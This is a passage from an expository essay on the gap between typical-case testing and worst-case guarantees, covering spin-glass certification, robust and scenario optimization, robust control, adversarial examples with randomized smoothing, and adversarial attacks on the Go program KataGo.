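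Hiding the assignment well, which theorists call *quiet planting*, is difficult. Adding a pattern to W that rewards the secret assignment changes the largest eigenvalue, which anyone can check. Bandeira and colleagues keep all the eigenvalues the same and change only the directions of the eigenvectors. In a random matrix with n = 10,000, about 67 eigenvalues lie above 1.9, and any assignment in the space spanned by their eigenvectors would score at least 1.9. Normally this 67-dimensional space is randomly oriented and is not close to any assignment of +1s and −1s. The planter rotates it until it very nearly contains the secret assignment.

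A detector then has to decide whether a 67-dimensional space comes close to some list of +1s and −1s. Bandeira and colleagues study this through the other 9,933 dimensions, by considering 9,933 random data points in 10,000-dimensional space. The points either spread equally in all directions or spread very little along one secret direction, that of the hidden assignment. If there were sufficiently more points than dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of the data would reveal the secret direction. But there are fewer points than dimensions here, so there are always directions in which the data do not spread at all, and finding one is not evidence of a hidden assignment. The detector would have to recognize that one direction with very little spread consists of +1s and −1s.

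### The low-degree method

Nobody can prove that every efficient algorithm fails at this task, since that would imply P ≠ NP. Bandeira and colleagues instead rule out tests that are polynomials of low degree in the data. For a polynomial f, they compare its average on planted data with its average on random data, relative to its usual fluctuation on random data. The *low-degree advantage* is the largest value of

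(average of f on planted data − average of f on random data) / (standard deviation of f on random data)

over all polynomials of degree at most D. If it stays bounded as n grows, no such polynomial separates the two kinds of data reliably, at least by this measure.

Low-degree polynomials are a plausible stand-in for efficient algorithms because many efficient algorithms amount to evaluating one. For example, a computer can find a matrix's largest eigenvalue by multiplying the matrix by itself about log n times, and each entry of the result is a polynomial of degree about log n in the original entries. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that, for a broad class of problems, bounded advantage at a degree slightly above log n means that no polynomial-time test works. Wein's survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) explains that the extra degree is there "to be safe".

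For the hidden assignment, the advantage stays bounded at every degree well below n/log n, a much wider range than the conjecture requires. Bandeira and colleagues take this to suggest that detection needs nearly exponential time. They proved the bound on polynomials and showed that a better certificate would yield a detector, but it is still a conjecture that no efficient algorithm can succeed where low-degree polynomials fail.

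There is also direct evidence that certification is hard. Kunisky and Bandeira proved that even degree-4 sum-of-squares proofs, which are much more sophisticated than the eigenvalue bound, almost never certify a bound noticeably below 2.

This would also explain why a standard search method does badly here. Many optimization methods relax the problem to an easier one, solve that exactly, and round the result. The relaxed optimum is always an upper bound on the true maximum, so these methods produce a certificate even when only a good solution is needed. Bandeira and colleagues suggest that they fall short of 1.526 because they are solving the harder problem of certification. Montanari's algorithm reaches that value without proving anything about its matrix.

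### Counterexamples from 2025 and 2026

Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* that the method's predictions match the limits of the best known algorithms for many problems, such as finding a hidden clique in a random graph. But they could prove only modest consequences. For strings of bits whose order doesn't matter, a vanishing advantage means that no test works once a little noise is added. For matrices, they could rule out only tests that count small patterns of fixed size, and not tests based on eigenvalues.

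Hopkins's conjecture required that the random data consist of independent entries, that the planted data look the same after any relabelling, and that the task survive some noise. The noise condition excludes Gaussian elimination, which breaks down when a few equations are wrong.

These conditions were too weak. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, hid an error-correcting code in a random graph. The advantage is exactly zero up to a degree close to n, yet a decoder finds the code in time n^O(log n), far less than the conjecture's general form allows. That is still more than polynomial time, so the version about polynomial-time algorithms stood for another year.

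*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then refuted that version as well. In Mao's planted graphs, any small enough set of edges looks exactly like a set of coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials have no advantage in telling them from random graphs. Mao's test takes part of a graph's table of edges, adds rows made of products of the existing rows, and checks whether the columns are linearly independent. The columns are almost always independent in a random graph but never in a planted one, even after coin tosses replace a small fixed share of the edges. The test runs in time proportional to the size of the graph.

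Both constructions depend on deliberately added algebraic structure. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a more natural example. In one version, a small share of the data points sit exactly at the origin, where ordinary data points never are. Looking for points at the origin detects this at once, even if the points are slightly displaced, but the low-degree method predicts that the problem is hard. The entries of the random data are not independent, so the example falls outside Hopkins's original conditions, but researchers have often applied the method outside those conditions too.

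None of these algorithms detects the hidden assignment in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick problem or improves on the certificate of 2, but they weaken the general argument that no efficient algorithm can. The data in Bandeira and colleagues' argument form a rectangular table, with 9,933 rows and 10,000 columns in the example, and Buhai and colleagues already had a polynomial-time counterexample for such tables in 2025. The claim now rests more on evidence specific to this problem: the polynomial bound, the failure of degree-4 proofs, and the lack of visible algebraic structure.

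Researchers still use the method with this caution. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) presents its results as conditional evidence, and *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) studies a strictly more powerful class of tests to strengthen the evidence. Mao leaves open which extra condition would repair the conjecture.

### When a search stops improving

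Suppose a tester wants to know whether any assignment scores above 1.6. Montanari's algorithm finds one that scores about 1.526 and stops. If the matrix is random, that is the true worst case, so no assignment scores above 1.6.

Now suppose the matrix contains a hidden assignment that scores 1.9. An efficient search that reliably scored higher on such matrices than on random ones would tell the two kinds apart. If no efficient method can do that, this search stops at about 1.526 here too, as would any better one invented later. The tester therefore gets about the same best score whether the worst case is 1.526 or 1.9. Someone who drew the matrix at random can rely on Parisi's formula, but only because they know how the matrix was made, which efficient searching cannot reveal.

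Search can also miss violations that exist in huge numbers. In *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, Huang and Sellke (2025) studied assignments in the same model for which changing any single sign lowers the score by at least a fixed amount. Exponentially many such assignments exist, but they proved that algorithms based on polynomials of degree well below n almost never find one. If these assignments were the violations, a tester using such algorithms would almost always find no violations.

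The comparison with testing has a limit, because a weaker guarantee is easy to get here. The eigenvalue bound is only 31% above the true maximum. With 10,000 people, a tester can almost always prove in one short computation that no assignment scores above 2.01. The tester probably can't prove the same for 1.6, although it is almost certainly true of a random matrix. As with random formulas, the guarantee is hard to get only when the margin is small. Testing random assignments would not reveal the difference, because on average they exceed 1.6 with probability 10^-2782 and 2.01 with probability 10^-4389.

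## Robust optimization: sampling uncertain constraints or covering them all

An engineer can change a design, whereas someone testing a logic formula or a random matrix has to take it as given. If nobody can prove that a bridge will hold under every load, adding steel may make the proof easy, so a guarantee can require more steel instead of more computing time.

*Robust optimization* deals with choices of this kind. The designer picks a list of numbers x, such as the thickness of each beam, and wants the cheapest design that meets a requirement f(x, u) ≤ 0. The parameter u, say the load, is uncertain, and the designer knows only that it lies in some *uncertainty set* U. The *robust counterpart* of the design problem is

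minimize the cost of x, subject to f(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u in U.

Violations here are values of u, and a solution of the robust counterpart has none in U.

Designers who use a single best estimate of u often get fragile designs, because the optimal design usually meets some requirement with no margin. In one standard test problem from linear optimization, random errors of at most 0.1% in the coefficients make the optimal solution break a requirement half the time. The average shortfall is 125% of the required amount.

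Goerigk and Schöbel (2015), in *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization*, give bridges, aircraft and nuclear power plants as examples where full protection makes sense. But a railway timetable that every train keeps no matter what happens would need such long buffer times that nobody would want to use it.

### When covering every case is easy

Suppose the requirement is a₁x₁ + … + a₁₀₀x₁₀₀ ≤ b, and each coefficient a_j may lie anywhere within d_j of its estimate â_j. The uncertainty set is a box with 2^100 corners, but nobody has to visit them. Whatever the other coefficients do, the worst thing a_j can do is move by d_j in the direction that raises the sum. The requirement therefore holds on the whole box exactly when

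(â₁x₁ + … + â₁₀₀x₁₀₀) + (d₁|x₁| + … + d₁₀₀|x₁₀₀|) ≤ b.

A single worst-case inequality replaces the infinitely many that the uncertainty set U generates. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, explain that the robust counterpart of a linear problem is also linear whenever U is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. If U is an ellipsoid, the counterpart is somewhat harder, but computers can still solve it efficiently.

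The worst case is harder to find when a constraint contains products of uncertain numbers. Suppose the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick score of u must stay below some bound for every list u of numbers between −1 and +1. Without the terms that pair a person with themselves, the score is linear in each number, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every number is −1 or +1. Checking the requirement is then the certification problem of the previous section, which is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices. If U is a ball instead of a box, the requirement can be checked by computing the largest eigenvalue. Bertsimas and colleagues report that, for quadratic constraints in general, the robust counterpart is likewise tractable if U is a single ellipsoid but NP-hard if U is a polyhedron or the intersection of several ellipsoids.

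A robust problem can be hard even when u has only two possible values. Finding the shortest route through a network is easy, but finding the route that minimizes the longer of its travel times under two scenarios is NP-hard. In all these cases, the difficulty comes from the form of the requirement and the shape of U, not from how rarely violations occur.

A worst-case guarantee can even take less time to compute than an exact limit on probability. In an example from Bertsimas and colleagues, an investor divides money among ten assets and wants a high expected return with little chance of a loss. Limiting the probability of a loss exactly, under a distribution built from 300 past monthly returns, is NP-hard. Their robust versions instead require the portfolio to lose nothing for any returns in a chosen set. They solved 600 robust problems in under ten minutes, while eight exact ones took 5.2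 hours. The exact portfolios lowered the probability of a loss by at most two or three percentage points compared with the better robust ones. When the researchers changed the past returns at random by up to 2%, one of the robust methods always did better than the exact one.

### The scenario approach

If the robust counterpart is intractable, or nobody can describe U, a designer can use the *scenario approach*, which draws N independent values of u from some distribution and minimizes the objective over the designs x that meet the requirement for all N values. The resulting design has a clean record on those samples by construction, but the usual formula for a clean record does not apply directly because the designer chose the design to fit them.

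The formula still holds with a single design variable. Suppose a town builds the lowest levee that would have held back each of N independent flood peaks, so the levee is as high as the highest peak. Its violation probability exceeds ε only if none of the N peaks fell in the top fraction ε of the distribution. This has probability at most (1 − ε)^N, the same expression used to derive the rule of three.

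With d design variables, up to d samples can hold the solution in place. These are the *support constraints*, the ones whose removal would allow a cheaper design. On a flat sheet of paper, for example, the lowest point of a region with straight sides is normally where two sides meet. In 2008 Campi and Garatti proved that the violation probability V of the scenario design satisfies

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ (N choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

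The right-hand side is the chance that an event of probability ε happens fewer than d times in N tries. For d = 1, it is the levee formula. The theorem requires a unique solution and a problem that is convex in x, which roughly means that mixing two acceptable designs gives another acceptable one. The problem can depend on u in arbitrarily complicated ways, so the approach also works for many problems whose robust counterpart is NP-hard. Picallo and Dörfler (2019) note in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* that the bound is exact when the solution has d support constraints.

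The theorem involves two probabilities. The violation probability concerns future values of u. The confidence error β is the chance that the samples were so unrepresentative that the violation probability exceeds ε after all. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, give a simple sufficient sample size:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d).

For d = 10 and β = 10^-6, the bracket is 13.8 + 10 = 23.8. Bounding the violation probability at 1% then takes about 4,800 samples, and bounding it at one in a million takes about 48 million. Solving the binomial formula numerically reduces these to about 3,300 and 33 million. Raising the confidence by lowering β from 10^-6 to 10^-12 adds only about 2,800 samples at the 1% level. But a bound 10,000 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many samples, and no finite number brings it to zero.

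Sampled designs can also be too cautious. Picallo and Dörfler consider a design with 30 variables that must fit inside a ball whose radius follows a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. If the designer accepts a 5% violation probability, the design may extend to a radius of 1.35. With a confidence error of one in a thousand, the theorem requires 923 samples. The smallest sampled radius then averages −0.21, so there is usually no solution. The theorem allows for 30 support constraints, but here only the smallest ball matters. Picallo and Dörfler's method uses this to discard the five tightest samples while still proving the 5% bound, and it reaches an average radius of 0.49.

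### Stability of control systems

Covering and sampling differ most sharply in robust control, the design of feedback controllers for machines whose exact properties are uncertain. A controller that keeps the model of an aircraft steady might make the real aircraft oscillate if its mass or stiffness differs from the model's.

Engineers measure how much error a control loop tolerates with the *structured singular value*, μ. Let a matrix M describe how the loop responds to modelling errors at a given frequency. Let Δ be a matrix of such errors, with zeros wherever the model is exact. The loop is on the brink of instability when the determinant of I − MΔ is zero, and

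1/μ = the size of the smallest allowed Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0.

So 1/μ is a margin, the distance to the nearest violation. Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so in practice engineers compute an upper bound, which certifies that errors below a certain size are harmless, and a lower bound, which comes from a harmful error they have found.

Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, note that many worst-case problems in robust control are NP-hard, and study sampling as an alternative. The engineer draws N sets of parameter values, computes the control loop's performance for each, and records the worst result. The chance that more than a fraction ε of all parameter values would give a worse result is at most (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.1% and 99.9% confidence, N is about 6,900, regardless of how many uncertain parameters the aircraft has.

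The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of parameters because sampling supports a much weaker claim than a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a loop has 20 uncertain parameters, each between −1 and +1, and is unstable only if all of them exceed 0.9. Under uniform sampling, the violation probability is 0.05^20, or about 10^-26, so the loop will almost certainly be stable in all 6,900 samples. With 40 parameters, the probability is about 10^-52. But an error of just over 0.9 in every parameter still causes instability, so the nearest violation is no further away. As with random formulas, greater size improves typical behaviour but increases the computation needed for exact checking.

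In *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-ROMULOC*, Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2018) tried both approaches on a model of DEMETER, a French satellite with four long, flexible appendages. Gravity kept engineers from measuring its inertia and vibrations precisely on the ground. For the sampled designs, the researchers aimed only for a violation probability of 10%, with a confidence error of 10^-9.

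With two axes of rotation and two appendages, the model has five uncertain parameters, so its uncertainty set has 32 corners. The worst-case design took 46 seconds and the sampled design 1,750. With three axes, there are eight parameters and 256 corners, and the worst-case design took 14,111 seconds and the sampled design 16,387. The worst-case method was faster both times, but its running time grew about 300-fold, while that of sampling grew about ninefold.

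The worst-case method was also more pessimistic. For the three-axis controller it designed, it guaranteed that a measure of sensitivity to disturbances would stay below 8.1, while the worst value in random samples was 1.34. The controller from the sampled design did better, with a worst sampled value of 0.66. A separate worst-case analysis failed to find a finite bound for either controller. The design step had already supplied a bound for the first controller, so a failed certification is not evidence of a violation. For the second controller, the only evidence of good performance is the sampled results.

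### Uncertainty budgets

Protecting a linear constraint against the whole box means assuming that all 100 coefficients take their worst values at once. In 2004 Bertsimas and Sim proposed guarding against only Γ of them doing so, where Γ is the *uncertainty budget*. The requirement becomes

(â₁x₁ + … + â₁₀₀x₁₀₀) + (the sum of the Γ largest of the numbers d_j|x_j|) ≤ b.

There are about 8 × 10^22 ways to choose 24 coefficients out of 100, but only the choice with the largest effects matters, and the problem can still be written as a linear problem. According to *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026), budgeted uncertainty sets are among the most popular in practice and are used in inventory planning, power grids and vehicle routing.

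Bertsimas and Sim proved that if n coefficients vary independently and symmetrically around their estimates, a budget of Γ keeps the violation probability to at most e^(−Γ²/2n). For n = 100, a budget of about 30 lowers this bound to 1%. Under their sharper estimate, 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, a budget of about 24 is enough.

To see why so few are enough, suppose every d_j|x_j| equals 1. Full protection then needs a reserve of 100 between the estimated sum and b. If each coefficient independently moves up or down by its full amount with equal probability, most of the moves cancel, and their sum is typically around 10 in size. A reserve of 24 covers about 99% of cases.

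The 1% figure applies only when the coefficients vary at random, not when an adversary chooses them. An adversary can move all 100 in the harmful direction, which raises the sum by 100 and always exceeds the reserve of 24. The design still has a worst-case guarantee over a smaller set of changes. It holds if the adversary moves 24 coefficients all the way, or all 100 by 24% of their range. This guarantee is useful if the adversary is limited, for instance if an attacker can tamper with at most 20 of 100 sensors.

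### From samples to a guarantee by way of a margin

A point lies inside a disc if it is on the inner side of each of the infinitely many lines tangent to the disc. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (Lauer, 2023) illustrates a point that is on the inner side of five sampled lines but on the wrong side of 20% of all the tangent lines. If the point must clear the same five lines by a margin, it is certain to lie in the disc.

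For example, five evenly spaced lines tangent to a disc of radius 1 form a pentagon whose corners lie 1/cos 36° = 1.24 from the centre, outside the disc. A point at a corner violates every constraint whose direction is within 36° of its own, which is 72° out of 360°, or 20% of the constraints. Requiring a margin of 0.2 moves each line inward to a distance of 0.8 from the centre. The corners of the smaller pentagon are 0.99 from the centre, so every point in it lies inside the disc and satisfies all of the infinitely many constraints.

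The same reasoning works whenever the requirement cannot change too abruptly. Suppose that moving u by a distance r changes f(x, u) by at most L × r, and that every u in U lies within r of some tested value. If the design passes each test with a margin of at least L × r, no violation exists anywhere in U. The tests can therefore be part of a guarantee, but it also requires a proven limit L on how fast f changes and a proof that the tests leave no large gaps. Passing tests on random samples provides neither. The 60-bit program has no useful L, because one string can be harmless while a neighbouring string causes the program to delete the user's files.

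Closing the gaps can require a very large number of tests. With 20 parameters between −1 and +1, covering every combination of values to within 0.1 in each parameter takes 10^20 tests. If the margin is large enough that 0.5 will do, 2^20 tests are enough, or about a million. Guarantees were also easiest to obtain at large margins for random formulas and for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick problem.

Lauer's own theorem is a statistical result that bounds the violation probability by the sum of three terms: a penalty for samples that miss the margin γ, a measure of the constraints' flexibility divided by γ, and √(ln(1/δ)/2N), where δ is the confidence error and N is the number of samples. The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of design variables, and it holds for nonconvex problems. But it stays above zero even for a design that never fails. With δ = 10^-6, the last term alone needs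 about 69,000 samples to fall below 1%.

### Overcautious designs and assumed distributions

Critics usually object that robust optimization gives every value in U equal weight, however unlikely, and accepts a worse solution in exchange for unnecessary protection. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007) argue in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* that worst-case designs can even be less safe. They compare two controllers for a machine with two uncertain parameters. Controller A keeps the machine stable as long as neither parameter is off by more than 49.6, and controller B does so only up to 46.4, so a worst-case comparison favours A.

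If errors can be as large as 48, B fails for 0.2% of the possible parameter values. If they can reach 60, A fails for 16% and B for 7.5%. A designer who isn't sure that the errors stay below 50 might sensibly prefer B. The worst-case guarantee for A is correct, but it covers only the set the designer specified and doesn't show how quickly failures increase outside it.

Yet the case for B also rests on an assumption about how likely large errors are. Chen and colleagues grant that designers generally don't know this. They rely on a weaker premise, that errors are equally likely in every direction and that small errors are more likely than large ones. This seems reasonable for manufacturing tolerances but less so for wear, which tends to cause errors in one direction, and it fails against an adversary.

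The scenario approach has the same weakness. Its theorem holds for any distribution, but the samples must come from the distribution the design will encounter in use. If no event is more than k times as likely in use as in sampling, a violation probability of 1% can grow to at most k%. No finite k exists against an adversary who can choose a violation.

Zieglmeier and colleagues draw their scenarios from a controller's own past prediction errors, so they need no theory of what causes the errors. On models of a Boeing 747 and a two-tank system, their method violated the constraints much less often than the standard controller. However, the samples can only represent disturbances like those already recorded. An adaptive version adds new errors as they occur, but it can record a gust stronger than any before only after the gust has hit the aircraft.

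*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys a middle way, in which the designer guards against every distribution in some family, such as all those with a given mean and variance. How much this reduces the reserve depends on the family. In the example with 100 coefficients, a reserve of 100 rules out violations, and a reserve of 24 holds them near 1% if the coefficients are independent. Suppose instead that the designer knows only the averages, that the coefficients are uncorrelated, and that each typically moves by its full amount. A bound that Bertsimas and colleagues report, 1/(1 + Δ²) for a reserve of Δ standard deviations, then requires a reserve of 99.5 to keep violations below 1%. The reserve must be this large because uncorrelated coefficients can still all jump together almost 1% of the time. Nearly all of the reduction from 100 to 24 therefore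 comes from assuming independence.

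## Image classifiers: low error under random noise and errors close by

Tests on samples can support a guarantee if there is a proven limit on how abruptly the system's behaviour changes. For a neural network that labels photographs, multiplying the limits for each layer gives such a limit, but it is usually far too loose to help. The network also mislabels images very close to ones it labels correctly.

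An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers have studied inputs disguised to fool classifiers since 2004, when the targets were spam filters. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a photograph could make neural networks mislabel it. To find such a change, an attacker who has the network calculates how each pixel affects the score of a wrong label, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score, and repeats this, keeping the total change within a set limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that this attack usually succeeds even on images the network originally got right.

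For an image classifier, a violation is a wrongly labelled image within a permitted distance of a correctly labelled photograph. Typical compliance can mean accuracy on ordinary photographs or on photographs with random noise added, and the two measures behave differently.

### Accuracy with and without an attacker

The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the best ordinary classifiers with 186 models trained to resist attack, mostly by including adversarial examples in the training data. The best ordinary model labels 91.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The most robust model labels 78.8% correctly, which falls to 62.1% when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 4 steps on a 255-step scale. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. The most robust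 model reaches 93.6%, which falls to 75.3% under attacks of up to 8 steps. The newest robust models in the comparison date from 2024.

Accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for a range of robust models on the same 1,000 photographs. Two of the models each label 75.3% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but under attack one model's accuracy falls to 38.8% and the other's to 47.0%.

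Accuracy under attack isn't a guarantee either, because it depends on how well the attacker searches. One model in the same comparison scores 48.4% against a standard attack and 42.4% against a stronger combination of attacks. As with the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick problem, search bounds the worst case from only one side, so the model's true worst-case accuracy may be below 42.4%.

### Why harmless noise implies nearby errors

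Suppose a computer makes noisy copies of a photograph by adding to each pixel value a separate random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. The classifier mislabels a fraction u of these copies. How far from the original photograph is the nearest image that it mislabels?

The answer is simplest if a flat boundary separates the correctly labelled images from the errors. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single bell-curve draw with standard deviation s. Let z(u) be the number of standard deviations that such a draw exceeds with probability u. If the noise crosses the boundary with probability u, the boundary must lie at a distance of exactly

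s × z(u).

An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. If 0.01% of noisy copies get a wrong label, z(u) is about 3.7, so the nearest error is 3.7s away. The squared length of the noise is the sum of 150,528 squares that average s², so its typical length is s × √150,528, or 388s. The classifier correctly labels 9,999 out of 10,000 copies with random changes of that length, but fails after a change about a hundred times smaller in one particular direction. Random noise hardly ever points in that direction, because it spreads over 150,528 dimensions.

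Lowering the error rate under noise moves the nearest error away very slowly. Reducing the rate a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 0.0001%, moves a flat boundary from 3.7s to 4.8s away. Pushing it to 10s requires an error rate below about 10^-23, and by the rule of three a tester would need about 4 × 10^23 noisy copies without an error to confirm that rate. Making the classifier tolerate stronger noise is more effective, because doubling s at the same error rate doubles the distance.

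Real boundaries are not flat, so *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a theorem about bell-curve noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose the noise lands in a set of errors with probability u, and we enlarge the set by adding every point within a distance t of it. The theorem shows that, for a given u, the noise is least likely to land in the enlarged set if the original set has a flat boundary. In that case, the probability of landing there is the probability that a bell-curve draw exceeds z(u) − t/s standard deviations, which is one half when t = s × z(u). So whatever the shape of the error set, at least half of all noisy copies lie within s × z(u) of an error.

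The theorem's bound applies to noisy copies and can fail for the clean photograph. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere inside a ball centred on the photograph and wrong everywhere outside it. If 0.01% of noisy copies fall outside, the ball's radius is about 391s, so the clean photograph is about 391s from the nearest error. A typical noisy copy is about 388s from the centre, which puts it within 3s of an error.

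Experiments can show whether real classifiers resemble the flat boundary or the ball. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, Ford and colleagues found the noise scale at which 1% of the noisy copies of each test image were mislabeled, then searched for the error nearest the clean image. Most distances were close to the flat-boundary prediction. For a picture of a panda, noise of length 31 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246. The researchers found one at 0.189, and an error with a different label at only 0.024. One network trained on handwritten digits did not fit the pattern, because it resisted small attacks but did no better under noise.

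Because of this link, testing with random noise is also an easy way to check proposed defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that made errors harder to find with the usual search but did not move them further away. None of them improved accuracy under noise.

### Voting over noisy copies

The same geometry can be used to build a classifier that comes with certificates. In *randomized smoothing*, a computer makes many noisy copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each, and returns the label with the most votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that if at most a fraction u of all possible noisy copies vote for any other label, with u below one half, the winning label cannot change within a distance of

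R = s × z(u).

An attacker who shifts the image by a distance r does the most damage when all the dissenting copies lie beyond a flat boundary and the shift is straight toward it. The boundary is then s × z(u) from the original image and s × z(u) − r from the shifted one. If r is less than s × z(u), the shifted image is still on the near side, so fewer than half of its noisy copies dissent and the winner stays the same.

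The proof makes no assumption about the ordinary classifier, which may have errors right next to the image. It works because voting limits how fast the result can change. Since z(u) changes by at most 1/s per unit of distance, a margin at the image guarantees that the result stays the same within some distance of it.

We have to estimate u from a sample because we can't run every possible noisy copy. If all n votes agree, solving (1 − u)^n = 0.001 gives a 99.9% confidence bound on u. For n = 100,000, the bound is u = 0.000069, and z(u) is about 3.8. The certified distance is therefore only 3.8s even when every vote agrees, although the true safe distance might be infinite.

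Each further step costs more than the one before. The chance that a bell-curve draw exceeds k standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−k²/2), so the number of unanimous votes needed grows roughly like e^(k²/2):

| Certified distance | Unanimous votes needed |
|---|---|
| 3s | 5,100 |
| 4s | 218,000 |
| 5s | 24 million |
| 6s | 7 billion |

On Cohen and colleagues' hardware, 100,000 votes on an ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. At that speed, certifying a radius of five standard deviations of the noise would take over seven hours per picture, and certifying six would take about three months.

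The alternative is stronger noise, which makes the pictures harder to recognize. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was 67% accurate at s = 0.25, and it was both correct and certified to a distance of 0.5 for 49% of pictures. It could not be certified to a distance of 1 at that noise level with 100,000 votes, because the limit is 3.8 × 0.25 = 0.95. At s = 0.5, accuracy fell to 57%, and the classifier was correct and certified to a distance of 1 for 37% of pictures. At s = 1, accuracy was 44%, and it was correct and certified to a distance of 3 for 12%. For comparison, changing all 150,528 pixel values by 4 steps out of 255 is a distance of about 6.1, well beyond all of these certified distances.

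So certificates are easiest to get for pictures on which the classifier behaves best under noise, contrary to the claim that guarantees are hardest where behaviour is best. But accuracy on ordinary photographs suffers. The base classifier also has to train on noisy pictures. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that the share of certified pictures drops sharply without such training.

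Recent work mostly tries to reduce the computation that certification needs. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual number of votes comes from a worst-case analysis, and that a hundredth or a thousandth as many are enough with little loss. They extend the method to models that answer in text by using a second model to sort the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. Their certificates cover changes to the image but not to the wording of the request.

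Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a weaker guarantee that needs fewer runs. With about 2,000 runs per picture, ordinary smoothing correctly classifies 56% of ImageNet pictures and certifies them to a distance of 0.14. Their method needs one run for the certificate and 50 to choose the label. It guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future pictures will be approved even though an attacker has changed their label. This still covers every small change an attacker might make, but it no longer protects each individual picture, so an attacker who can choose which picture to alter may succeed much more than 5% of the time.

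Other researchers build networks whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so a single run gives a certificate without sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters, and certified accuracy kept improving with size. Another option is exact verification, which analyses an existing network's arithmetic.

### KataGo: superhuman and exploitable

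In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups that they surround completely. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the size of this search in *visits* per move, and with 64 visits KataGo already plays better than any human.

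*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It loses to human amateurs, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not respond until it is too late, though novices can easily learn the defence.

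Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of hardening such programs. KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training games. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. They also trained a new program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. They then trained new attackers against each defence:

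| Defence | Style of attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training the attacker took only 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

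The defences had some effect. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and in the nine-round training the attacker's side used 18 times as much as the defender's. But a defender that had beaten every attacker so far still lost to the next one, so its record against known attacks did not reliably predict its worst-case performance.

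KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, attributed the failures to what happens in ordinary games. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so there is too little data to learn them well, and they come in an enormous number of variants. Each attacker probably finds and exploits only one or two of the weaknesses. The gift attack involves the repetition rule, whose exact form makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The network's predictions do not change with the rule even where it decides the game.

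Two events in 2026 show that the typical case and the worst case still differ greatly. In July the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game and KataGo limited to 20 seconds per move, as 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports. In August Ke Jie, winner of eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by playing deliberately chaotic moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone advantage. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his remark but does not name a program version or give game records, so the nine-stone figure is only Ke's claim.

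### Will better average performance close the gap?

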